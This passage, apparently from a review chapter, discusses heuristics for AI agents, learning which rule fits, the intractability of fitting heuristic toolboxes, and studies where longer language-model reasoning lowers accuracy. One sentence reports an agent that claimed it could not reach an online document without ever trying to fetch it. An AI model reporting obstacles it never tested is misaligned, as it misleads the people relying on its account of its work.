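Fu and Sridharan describe this as weighted tallying and also cite the recognition heuristic. By the definitions used so far, it is a linear rule that uses all three of its cues for every candidate, and so is neither of these. The third cue requires a lot of prior processing. Their program started with 3,983 attributes that people associate with everyday objects, such as "emits light", and combined them into 2,508 concepts, each a group of up to five attributes that tend to occur together. It then counted how often each user's past requests involved each concept and identified which concepts tended to follow one another.

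For the test, five people described their household routines, which the researchers turned into ten sessions per person. They then replaced object names with vaguer words in four stages, so that "apple" became "fruit", "food", "object" and finally "it". This gave 3,000 ambiguous requests. The assistant learned from nine of a user's sessions and was tested on the tenth. The comparison model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, received the same history and reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows how often each method picked the right object when it was not allowed to ask.

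| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice after the logical filter | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 after the logical filter | 35.9% |
| Assistant without the user's history | 26.4% |
| Assistant with history counted by type of object | 25.7% |
| Assistant with history counted by single attribute | 29.3% |
| Assistant with history counted by concept | 46.8% |
| Full assistant, which also counts what follows what | 62.7% |
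| Full assistant without the logical filter | 49.0% |

When the methods could ask for clarification, the assistant asked in 26.6% of cases and GPT-5.1 in about 46%. When they chose instead of asking, the assistant was right 72.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 was right 41.1% of the time without the filter and 45.9% with it.

The assistant clearly did better than the language model on this test, with far less computation. But this is not a less-is-more effect, because accuracy rose from 26.4% to 62.7% as the assistant took in more about the user's past and organised it better. Counting the history by type of object added nothing, since a record of cups doesn't help with a mug, but counting it by concept helped because cups and mugs share concepts. When the right object had appeared no more than five times in a user's history, the full assistant found it in 44.6% of cases, compared with 16.2% when it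 counted by type.

Changing the cue weights over a fairly wide range altered accuracy by at most one percentage point, which does agree with the research on simple rules. Equal weights would have been an obvious further test, but they fall outside the range Fu and Sridharan report.

The test also favors a method that counts habits. The researchers made each user's preferences consistent across sessions and systematically different from those of other users, so that history would be useful. With another user's history, the assistant was right only 16.0% of the time, which is worse than with no history. Real people are less consistent, and a sixth user may not resemble the first five. The language model also had to find the habits by reading the record, and it might have closed some of the gap if it could have run a program to count them.

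### Whether another learner would do as well

The studies that compare agents with and without trees show that predicting teammates helps. They don't show that fast-and-frugal trees, the part of the design that comes from ecological rationality, are a good way to predict them. Testing this would require replacing only the trees with another prediction method and keeping the same planner, rules and attributes, which none of these studies does. The closest is the 2022 comparison with STEW, which measured predictions but not the team's results.

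The contests described earlier give no strong reason to expect fast-and-frugal trees to predict more accurately than other methods. Heuristics did best there with very few cases, whereas this agent learned from 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The Fort Attack examples contain somewhat less information than their number suggests, because they came from only a few games and consecutive states of a game are very similar. Even so, an ordinary decision tree or a set of boosted trees may well predict as accurately.

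The trees also lose most of their frugality when the agent stacks them. A single tree may stop after one or two attributes, but to predict one player's next action in Fort Attack, the agent runs eight trees and then another to combine their answers. With five other players, that makes 45 trees per step. If each of the eight reads two attributes that the others don't, together they read 16 of the 39. Reading fewer attributes matters little here anyway, because the simulator supplies all of them. Running the trees takes almost no time compared with the planning, which took just under half a second per goal in the household.

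A fair test would train the fast-and-frugal trees, an ordinary decision tree, boosted trees and a penalised regression on the same 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. It should also test the rule of predicting that an agent will repeat its last action. The experimenters would then put each predictor in the same agent and count wins or steps, because a more accurate predictor may not make a better teammate. For example, an error about an attacker at the far end of the field may not change the plan.

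### Transparency and quick revision

Dodampegama and Sridharan argue that the trees are accurate, that people can understand an agent built with them, and that such an agent can quickly revise what it has learned. In *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, they write that opaque methods make it hard to fix faults and to build trust in automated decisions.

Because the agent plans with explicit rules, it can answer questions about an action by looking up the rules and facts that led to it. When asked in Fort Attack why it had not moved to a certain cell, the agent replied that it had to shoot an attacker, who would have been out of range from there. In the household, it said it had not gone to get a water glass because it predicted that the human would. To explain a prediction about the human's behaviour, it can trace the tree branches that led to it.

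In the 2026 study, the researchers asked the household agent 32 questions of four kinds: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, why it believed something, and what would happen if someone acted differently. They compared the facts it retrieved with the planner's saved records. Between 88% and 100% of the retrieved facts were relevant, depending on the kind of question. The agent found 94% to 100% of the relevant facts for three kinds of question, but only 78% for questions about what would happen if someone acted differently.

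This is good evidence that the agent can report its own reasoning faithfully, but the study didn't measure whether people understand the answers or catch more errors by using them. Most of the transparency comes from the logical rules, which would remain if another learner replaced the trees. The trees help with the part of an answer about other agents. A single tree is easy to read, but fully explaining a prediction would require covering all the trees for that player and the tree that combines them.

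The argument about revision is strong against the large neural networks that these researchers criticise. A network that needs millions of training steps can't adapt to a new teammate in the middle of a game, whereas the agent can change a few cut-offs in a tree. The argument is weaker against other small models, because a computer can refit a regression or an ordinary decision tree to a thousand examples in well under a second. The studies don't report how long the trees take to revise, or how many observations they need before the revised predictions improve.

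The agent can also revise its rules. To measure the benefit, the researchers added a third agent to the household team and withheld 40% to 45% of its knowledge. The simulated human described in sentences what the better-informed agent could and couldn't do, for example that it couldn't put a cake into a microwave with a closed door. GPT-4o mini translated each sentence into a formal rule. The third agent also tried out its new actions in simulation. When an action failed, it used ordinary decision trees to work out which conditions it was missing. After three runs it had learned nearly all of the ten missing conditions on actions, and eight or nine of the 14 missing objects. With this knowledge, the team needed 24% fewer steps, mainly because the third agent could now make its own plans.

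## How an agent can find a rule that fits

Dodampegama and Sridharan chose fast-and-frugal trees by hand for Fort Attack. An agent can also look for a suitable rule itself by learning from its payoffs which heuristic does best, weighing the benefit of more computation against the resources required, or training beforehand on many tasks of the same kind.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
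|---|---|---|---|
| A designer chooses the rule | Knowledge of the environment and a list of heuristics | One rule with its cues | The designer misjudges the environment |
| The agent learns from payoffs | A set of heuristics and feedback on each decision | A probability of using each heuristic | Feedback is rare, or the best heuristic varies from problem to problem |
| The agent weighs computation against its cost | Probabilities, utilities and the price of computing | A decision to go on computing or to stop | The probabilities are wrong, or the weighing itself costs too much |
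| A network trains on many tasks | Thousands of related tasks | A network that learns new tasks from a few examples | The new task is unlike the training tasks |

### A designer chooses the rule

A designer who can't tell by inspection which rule fits can run simulations. Hertwig and colleagues describe a computer tournament in which ten strategies for two-player games played one another in 969 environments. The environments differed in how many actions each player had (2 to 20), how much the players' interests conflicted, and what share of the payoffs the players couldn't see (up to 80%). One simple strategy assumes that the opponent acts at random and picks the action with the highest average payoff. The most complex plays a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Such a tournament shows the designer which strategies do well in which environments,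 but the designer still has to know which of those environments the agent will face.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers should not build in human knowledge of this kind at all. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge one of the few ways to do better. But computing gets cheaper so quickly that general methods soon overtake the ones with built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue did in chess. Sutton therefore wants to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

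More computing power does not give an agent more cases to learn from. Simple strategies do best when samples are small and uncertainty is high, and in some fields new data arrives at a fixed rate. A portfolio optimiser, for example, needed about 3,000 months of returns to beat equal weights for 25 assets, but the standard monthly records of US share prices begin in 1926 and cover only about 1,200 months.

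Computation can sometimes make up for a lack of cases, though. Lichtenberg and Şimşek's Tetris program simulated its own examples, and the networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables applied what they had learned to new tables. The small-sample reply therefore holds only where an agent has few cases, no good simulator and no supply of similar tasks.

Sutton's argument is also stronger against hand-made cues, such as those in Tetris and Fort Attack, than against the heuristics that use them. An agent working from raw measurements would need another way to get good cues, and heuristics don't provide one.

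### The agent learns which heuristic pays

Suppose a designer installs several heuristics and leaves the choice among them to the agent. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory of how people make this choice, called strategy selection learning. Each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), a running total of what it has earned. The agent picks strategy i with probability

p(i) = q(i) ÷ (sum of q(j) over all strategies j)

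and after the decision it adds the payoff r to the strategy it used:

new q(i) = old q(i) + r

The other expectancies stay as they were. The starting values express the agent's initial preferences, and the larger they are, the less each new payoff matters.

Suppose the agent can use take-the-best or tallying, and each starts with an expectancy of 10. It picks take-the-best, gets the answer right and earns 1. The expectancies are now 11 and 10, so the chance of using take-the-best next time is 11/21, or 52%. It then picks tallying, gets the answer wrong and loses 1. The expectancies are now 11 and 9, so the chance of using take-the-best rises to 11/20, or 55%.

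How fast the agent learns depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose take-the-best is right 80% of the time in this environment and tallying 60%. The table shows roughly how many decisions the agent makes before it relies on take-the-best to a given extent, if each heuristic earns exactly its average payoff every time.

| Share of decisions made with take-the-best | Wrong answers earn 0 | Wrong answers cost 1 |
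|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 25 |
| 75% | 1,430 | 110 |
| 90% | 94,000 | 530 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, tallying also builds up a large total, and the ratio between its total and that of take-the-best changes very slowly. When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, tallying gains only 0.2 per use, compared with 0.6 for take-the-best.

The theory describes people fairly well. In experiments by Rieskamp and Otto, people choosing between investments moved within minutes towards a fast-and-frugal strategy if a single attribute determined the better option. *The importance of learning when making inferences* applies the theory to two studies by other researchers. In one, participants had to learn which strategy would succeed. In the other, participants adapted only slowly when the environment changed, as the update rule predicts. After the 530 decisions in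 the last row, the totals are about 270 and 30. If the two heuristics then swapped accuracies, the agent would need some 4,000 more decisions before it used them equally often.

An engineer could improve on strategy selection learning. If the agent finds out the right answer after each decision, it can work out what the unused heuristic would have chosen and score both. If the two heuristics make their mistakes independently, the better one is then ahead after 50 decisions about 99% of the time. Scoring both requires looking up the cues for both, so the agent gives up some frugality while it learns. If the agent sees only the payoff from its own choice, it faces a bandit problem, for which well-studied machine learning methods explore more efficiently than strategy selection learning does.

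A harder problem is that the theory gives each strategy a single total for all problems. Hertwig and colleagues note that a person with a screw to tighten reaches for a screwdriver without trying every tool in the box, because they have learned from past use that it suits the job. An agent that follows the update rule remembers only that the screwdriver has worked more often than the hammer. According to *When to use which heuristic*, the theory can explain how people adapt when all their problems are the same type. When the types are mixed, the agent has to look at each problem before it picks a strategy.

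### The agent weighs computation against its cost

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths built their account of resource rationality around that idea. Lieder (2020) presents it as the first standard of human rationality that is both realistic and mathematically precise. For an agent that can run the heuristics in a set H, the best one is the h that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

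where E is the average over the situations the agent meets. The cost may be time, energy or the price of looking up cues.

The same reasoning applies to one step within a decision. The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[utility of the best action after c] − (expected utility of the best action now) − cost(c)

and the agent should go on only while some computation has a positive value.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that A is better than B, and a right choice is worth 1. It can look up another cue, which is right 80% of the time and independent of what the agent already knows. The cue correctly favours A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and correctly favours B with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. An agent that follows the cue is therefore right with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, so the cue is worth 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, minus any penalty for looking it up.

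Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that A is better. Even if the cue favours B, A is still more likely to be better, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 is more than 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The agent would choose A whatever the cue showed, so checking it would not improve the choice. If the 90% came from a first cue, take-the-best would also stop there.

But if there are two such cues, and both favour B, then B is more likely to be better, by 0.064 to 0.036. Looking up both raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, although neither improves it alone. An agent that evaluates cues one at a time will miss this gain. An agent that considers every combination of cues will find it, but the calculation may use more resources than it saves.

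*When to use which heuristic* avoids most of that computation by having the agent learn from experience. The agent uses a problem's features to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, then picks the strategy with the best predicted balance of the two. In sorting, for example, insertion sort is fast on a nearly ordered list but slow on a long, jumbled one. This approach chose sorting algorithms better than earlier selection methods did.

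Resource rationality and ecological rationality both judge a strategy by how it performs in an environment, and both can recommend a heuristic, but they disagree about optimisation. In resource rationality, Lieder and Griffiths look for the best heuristic among those an agent can run, which requires a probability for each possible outcome. Gigerenzer's group regards this as optimisation under constraints and objects that, under uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so the averages this search needs can't be computed.

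If an agent's probabilities are right, a cue can't have negative value before subtracting the effort of using it, because the agent can always ignore what it finds. Resource rationality then justifies ignoring information only by that effort. But suppose the agent in the cue example estimated the 80% from a handful of cases, and the cue is really right 55% of the time. The agent expects to gain 10 percentage points, follows the cue, and drops from 70% accuracy to 55%. A rule that ignores the cue would take less effort, and it would be more accurate even if using the cue took none.

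Defenders of resource rationality can answer that the formula is a standard for judging strategies, which the agent doesn't have to compute. This answer works when there are records of past decisions, because researchers can use them to estimate both averages, much as Gigerenzer's group fits heuristics to some cases and scores them on others. With costs set to zero, the two camps would choose the same strategy from the same candidates and data. When future events are unlike any on record, neither camp can say beforehand which strategy is best, though Gigerenzer's group can point out that simple rules have fewer estimates to get wrong.

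### Heuristics that emerge from a limited learner

Strategy selection learning and resource rationality both start from a set of strategies that someone has already written down. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues asked whether a learner could come up with heuristics by itself. They used meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same kind from few examples.

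Each task is a series of paired comparisons with its own hidden weights for the attributes. For each pair, the network receives the attributes of both options, predicts which is better, and is then given the correct answer. Training adjusts the network to make few mistakes across thousands of such tasks and penalises it for complexity, measured by the information needed to specify its connections. After training, the connections stay fixed, and the network learns a new task only by updating its internal memory of the examples so far.

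What the network learned to do depended on what it could know about the attributes beforehand.

| What the network knows | Strategy that emerges |
|---|---|
| Which attribute matters most, which comes second, and so on | It decides on a single attribute |
| Whether each attribute speaks for or against an option | It weights all attributes equally |
| Neither | It combines several attributes with different weights |

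The second result arises because the best estimate is the same for every weight when the weights are known only to be positive, so equal weighting needs no learning. In the first case, the network still has to learn the direction of each attribute's effect, and a network with little capacity probably does best to use it on the most important attribute. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes both heuristics as the resource-rational solutions for their settings.

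Binz and colleagues then compared their model with people in three experiments on paired comparisons with continuous attributes, and found that it captured features of people's choices that other theories didn't explain. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) notes that earlier evidence that people use heuristics was mixed. According to the model, people may use a heuristic in one experiment and not in another because the experiments gave them different knowledge about the attributes.

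For an engineer, the third row of the table matters most. In it, a learner with limited capacity and no prior knowledge did not end up with a fast-and-frugal heuristic. That agrees with the contests described earlier, in which knowing the direction of the cues often mattered more than the choice of method. A network that decides on a single attribute still receives all of them, so it isn't frugal in the way take-the-best is. To reduce lookups, an engineer would have to let the network request attributes one at a time and penalize each request.

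### Tasks written by a language model

A meta-trained network learns the structure of its training tasks, so those tasks need to resemble the real environment. Binz and colleagues specified their training tasks by hand. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model write them. They call the resulting models ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

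They built one in three steps:

1. They asked a language model, Claude 2, for plausible prediction problems, such as predicting weight from the calories a person consumes, or whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein.
2. They had the language model fill each problem with numbers, which stand for true values and not for people's guesses. This gave about 10,000 problems for learning functions of one variable and about 10,000 for learning categories.
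3. They trained a transformer on the problems by meta-learning, so that it could pick up a new problem from the examples in front of it without any change to its connections.

About 75% of the functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the linear ones sloped upwards and passed close to zero. Jagadish and colleagues compared the problems with collections of real data sets and found similar statistics. The category problems, like the real ones, mostly had linear boundaries and depended mainly on a few attributes. This check is important because a language model learns from text, and people write more about some relations than about others.

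They then gave ERMI the tasks from 15 published experiments on function learning, category learning and decision making. It predicted people's individual responses better than several established models. It also shared many of people's difficulties, learning rising lines more easily than falling ones (its average squared error was 0.53 against 0.93) and doing worse on functions that repeat in cycles. In one experiment, people had drawn the curve they thought lay behind each of 24 scatter plots. The most informative comparison was with a network meta-trained on functions from a recipe that other researchers had designed by hand to match human expectations.

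| Squared distance from people's answers | Within the range of the data | Beyond that range |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the hand-made recipe | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| ERMI | 0.017 | 0.022 |

The result is good evidence that the language model's tasks come closer to what people expect of the world than the hand-made recipe does, but much weaker evidence that engineers should train machines this way, because a model can match people by repeating their mistakes. When people and ERMI extend a line beyond the data, both pull it towards zero. For example, Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, so a learner with this habit that had seen only warm days would guess too low when predicting Fahrenheit from Celsius near freezing.

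The right test for engineering would measure how accurate ERMI's predictions are on real tasks that the language model didn't write, and compare ERMI with the pretrained networks for tables, which come from the same kind of training. ERMI is also not a heuristic in the sense used so far, because it doesn't deliberately ignore information. Jagadish and colleagues call it ecologically rational because it is adapted to an environment, and they present its lack of hand-designed heuristics as an advantage.

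### How hard it is to find a good toolbox

Gigerenzer and his colleagues often argue that people can't be reasoning in the classical way, because the calculations would be intractable. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) makes the same objection to the adaptive toolbox. Each heuristic is quick to run, but the toolbox must first be fitted to its environment, and the paper argues that this step is intractable too. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) proves several stronger versions of the result.

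In their formal model, an environment consists of

- a list of events, each of which is present or absent in any given situation
- a list of situations
- a list of actions
- for every situation, the actions that are satisfactory in it.

A toolbox is a set of fast-and-frugal trees together with a selector, a tree of the same kind whose exits lead to heuristics instead of actions. In any situation, the selector picks a heuristic and the heuristic picks an action. The ecological rationality of the toolbox is

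er = (situations in which it picks a satisfactory action) ÷ (all situations)

The problem is to find a toolbox of heuristics whose ecological rationality in a given environment meets a set minimum, with limits on the number of heuristics and the number of cues in each.

Ten events and two actions allow 10! × 2¹⁰ × 2¹¹, or about 7.6 trillion, ways to write a single tree that uses every event once. But a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem intractable, because a method may not need to try them all. The proof of intractability shows that a fast method for fitting toolboxes could also be used to solve a problem already known to be hard.

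Suppose a district can build k fire stations, and every village must have a station or border a village that has one. Choosing the villages is an NP-hard problem called Dominating Set. To turn it into a toolbox problem, we treat each village as a situation in which the right action is to send help. Each village also has an event, which is present in its own situation and in those of its neighbours. We add one situation with no events, in which the right action is to do nothing. The toolbox may hold only one heuristic, with k cues. That heuristic can be right everywhere only if every village's situation contains at least one of its k cues, and the villages matching those cues are then the ones that should get the stations.

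An NP-hard problem has no method that is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time on every large case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Here "reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Rich and colleagues show that fitting a toolbox remains NP-hard

- for any fixed minimum er above zero
- when the environment is guaranteed to have a toolbox that is good enough
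- when the agent starts with a good toolbox and the environment changes by one event, situation or action
- when the toolbox has a single heuristic, or when each heuristic always picks the same action
- when there are only two actions, and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation.

The two-action result can apply only when the minimum er is above 50%. If at least one of the two actions is right in each situation, a toolbox that always picks the action that is right more often succeeds in at least half of the situations, and it is trivial to find.

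A small change in the environment can require rebuilding the whole toolbox, so an agent that tries one small adjustment at a time and keeps those that help can get stuck with a toolbox far worse than the best. *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues), used simulations to test whether evolution alone could have produced good toolboxes. The results suggested that it could not, even in an environment built to suit a toolbox, with one right action in each situation.

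### When finding a toolbox becomes tractable

Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, looked for restrictions that would make the problem manageable. Limits on the number of heuristics, their length, the number of cues or the required accuracy don't help, even when combined. Two restrictions on the environment help if both hold. The first is that there are few pieces of information, or few groups of pieces that always agree with one another. The second is that there are few actions, or few satisfactory actions in any one situation.

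The proof gives a method that lists every possible toolbox and tests each one. If several pieces of information always agree, the method keeps only one of them. Its running time grows explosively with the restricted numbers, but not with the rest of the problem. Since ten events already allow trillions of trees, the restricted numbers probably have to be very small for the problem to be solvable in practice, unless someone finds a better method.

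Sweers doubts that the real world contains few pieces of information or few actions, since the front page of one newspaper contains more than a hundred yes-or-no facts. It is more plausible that the information falls into a few groups and that few actions are satisfactory at any one time. However, the proof works only if the pieces in a group agree in every situation, and real cues mostly agree only some of the time. Dropping partly redundant cues could make the toolbox less accurate.

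These restrictions differ from the environmental structures that make heuristics accurate, such as steeply falling weights. Rich and colleagues stress the difference because researchers have studied the structures at length but the restrictions hardly at all. Sweers suggests checking whether steeply falling weights also make a good toolbox easier to find.

Finding a rule is hard largely because the rule must be short. Suppose a designer drops the limit on length and knows that some single tree is right in every situation. A program can then find such a tree quickly with a procedure that Ronald Rivest described in 1987. It looks for any cue and action such that the action is satisfactory in every remaining situation where the cue holds. It adds this pair to the tree, sets those situations aside and repeats. No choice can stop it from finishing, because a tree that handles all the situations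 also handles those that are left. In the fire-station example, the program would use every village as a cue. A machine that can look up cues easily doesn't need the most frugal rule, which is the one that is hard to find.

### Replies to the intractability results

Supporters of the toolbox might say that they never set a minimum standard for ecological rationality. Rich and colleagues answer that without one, an agent that always chose badly would count as rational. Supporters might also appeal to luck, since evolution is a random process. But allowing random steps doesn't help, under a second assumption that most computer scientists accept, and luck can't explain why the toolbox kept up with one change in the environment after another. Finally, supporters might cite the many experiments in which heuristics do well. But the researchers picked both the heuristic and the task, and people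 are good at finding pairs that match. The experiments show that good pairs exist, but not that evolution or learning tends to find them.

The most serious reply is that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which may never come up. Rich and colleagues accept this but say that the theory should then state which cases do come up, so that someone can prove them tractable. This is a reasonable demand on a theory of the human mind.

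An engineer has less reason to worry, because worst-case hardness is normal in machine learning. Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a table is also NP-hard, but CART grows useful trees by taking the best split at each step. Mathematicians have found the provably shortest tour through 85,900 points, although the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard in general. In the German cities data, ordering the cues by validity fitted nearly as well as the best possible order. The theorems rule out only a method that always succeeds, and an engineer can test a toolbox before using it and discard it if it does badly.

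The formal model also leaves out some heuristics. According to Sweers, tallying is one of two on Gigerenzer's list that can't be written as a fast-and-frugal tree. An agent that knows the direction of its cues can tally without searching for a cue order or exits. Whether a toolbox that includes tallying is easier to fit in general is an open question.

The theorems assume that P and NP differ. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that refutes a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this doesn't establish that P equals NP, so the toolbox results stand. But the hypothesis can no longer support the stronger claim that fitting a toolbox must take exponential time, rather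 than just more time than any fixed power of the problem's size. The refutation makes no practical difference for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Szeider also found that the computer-checked statement expresses the intended result correctly, though for a somewhat weaker bound.

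Rich and colleagues think the toolbox theory has lost an apparent advantage over Bayesian reasoning but is no worse off than it, since Bayesian reasoning is also intractable in general. They don't conclude that the theory is false. Similarly, an engineer who prefers heuristics for machines because they run quickly should also count the computation needed to find them, which depends on how much the designer already knows about the cues.

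## Limiting how long language models reason

Finding and applying a good rule both take computation. Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this reasoning, a word or part of a word, takes time and money to produce. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, tested six models that anyone can download and counted an average of 8,281 tokens of reasoning per question. This computation is generally useful. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, attribute much of the recent progress in what language models can solve to extra computation at answer time.

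Engineers can limit a language model's reasoning by capping it, cutting it short, training the model to write less, or skipping reasoning for some questions. These stopping rules save only computation, because the model has processed the whole question even if it answers at once. The heuristic take-the-best also uses less information, because it can stop looking up cues before it has seen them all.

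If shorter reasoning is nearly as accurate and uses much less compute, resource rationality already explains why an agent should stop, since a further step is worth taking only if its benefit outweighs the compute it uses. Computer scientists call this kind of decision metareasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, cite the view that metareasoning is a more promising goal than building the best possible agent for a given computer. If shorter reasoning is more accurate, which is a less-is-more effect, an agent should stop early even if it has unlimited compute.

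### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for less-is-more effects in language models. They used six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They expected reasoning to hurt the models' performance too, but only where the cause of the human failure also applies to a model. In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them. In another, it had to pick out a face it had just seen from five similar ones.

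| Accuracy | GPT-4o, at once | GPT-4o, after reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at once | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with hidden rules | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Spotting contradictions | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Choosing the best of four flats | 80% | 87% | 81% | 95% |

People make poor choices between flats after deliberating, probably because they can't hold dozens of facts in memory, but a language model has all the facts in its input, so reasoning helps it add them up.

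The third task on which reasoning did harm complicates the link to heuristics. A model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback. One feature matched the label for 80% of the vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique colour. When GPT-4o answered at once, it needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get all the labels right. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and it stayed at about eight vehicles out of ten for a long time. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning biased it towards the general rule. GPT-4o was more accurate when it computed less, because it used more of the information, whereas with reasoning it behaved like a one-cue heuristic in an environment with exceptions.

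In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues describe the effects on the other three tasks as mixed. They also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of answering with and without reasoning, and found more failures, and larger ones, in their own set. Psychology therefore helps to find tasks on which reasoning does harm, though we can't tell from a set chosen this way how common such tasks are.

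In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks for the same purpose and varied how long the models reasoned. In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less.

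Their grade-prediction task is the closest to research on cues. The models saw facts about each of 500 students, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best cue, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grade. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and its error rose. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, the model no longer had to guess which cues mattered. Its predictions improved, the shift away from study hours largely disappeared, and longer reasoning did hardly any harm.

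The effect varied between models even on this task, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning when it was given no examples. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. Some of their evidence comes from sampling five answers to the same question and ranking them by length. This is weaker evidence than asking for a longer or shorter answer, because a long answer may be a sign that the reasoning has already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length much more consistently among the ranked answers than when the researchers set the length.

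### Results from 2026

The models in those studies are now old, but newer ones show similarly mixed results. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models seven pictures from inside a piece of apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums, and asked them to work out what someone outside had done at each of six steps. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%, but reduced that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 15.5% to 8.0%. The task was the same, so the right amount of reasoning depends on the agent as well as the environment, as Simon's scissors would suggest.

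Other studies from 2026 vary the task instead:

- *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on single characters, such as checking for palindromes. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning, while reasoning made no difference to Gemma4-31B. The study also credits reasoning with the near-perfect scores of DeepSeek-R1-32B, but that model always reasons, so there is nothing to compare them with.
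- In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means in a social situation. It hurt on some trick questions about wording or everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right.
- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers questions about what other people believe. Long reasoning went together with wrong answers, which alone would prove little, but capping the number of tokens also reduced the failures.

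An agent that can search or run code can also reason when it should be using those tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that sent a problem to a code tool when it ran without reasoning, but with reasoning tried to do the calculation itself and got it wrong. In another case, the model concluded that it could not access an online document without first trying to fetch it. Such an agent needs separate rules for when to stop reasoning and when to stop searching.

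### How much of the reasoning is surplus

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupt a model's reasoning after each step and make it answer from what it has written so far. They call the reasoning after the first correct answer verbose if the model keeps that answer, and harmful if it later switches to a wrong one. In five models that process images and text, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average.

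Nobody can use that method in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also benefits from lucky guesses. Ten random guesses among four options have a 94% chance of including the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful reasoning was more common on open questions (24%), where lucky guesses are rarer, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Luck is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but it may still account for part of the ten points. Ordinary methods for stopping early cut verbose reasoning by up to half but did little to reduce harmful reasoning.

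Guan and colleagues made a larger measurement of this kind on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They had each model reason about each question 16 times, cut the reasoning about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 points below the peak. More reasoning after the peak did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On a standard set of mathematics problems, 79% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by less than 2 points, while on graduate-level science questions 61% came after it and accuracy fell by 17 points.

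The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than it looks, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance. An average run had about 33 cuts. If the model's true accuracy stayed at 50%, the best of 33 cuts with 16 answers each would still score about 75%. The measurements are therefore good evidence that much of the reasoning is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that cutting it would make models more accurate.

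### Why a further step can lower accuracy

A simple model shows how reasoning can help on one question and hurt on another. Suppose a model's current answer is right with probability p. Each further stretch of reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability a, and a wrong answer into a right one with probability b. After one more stretch, the answer is right with probability

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

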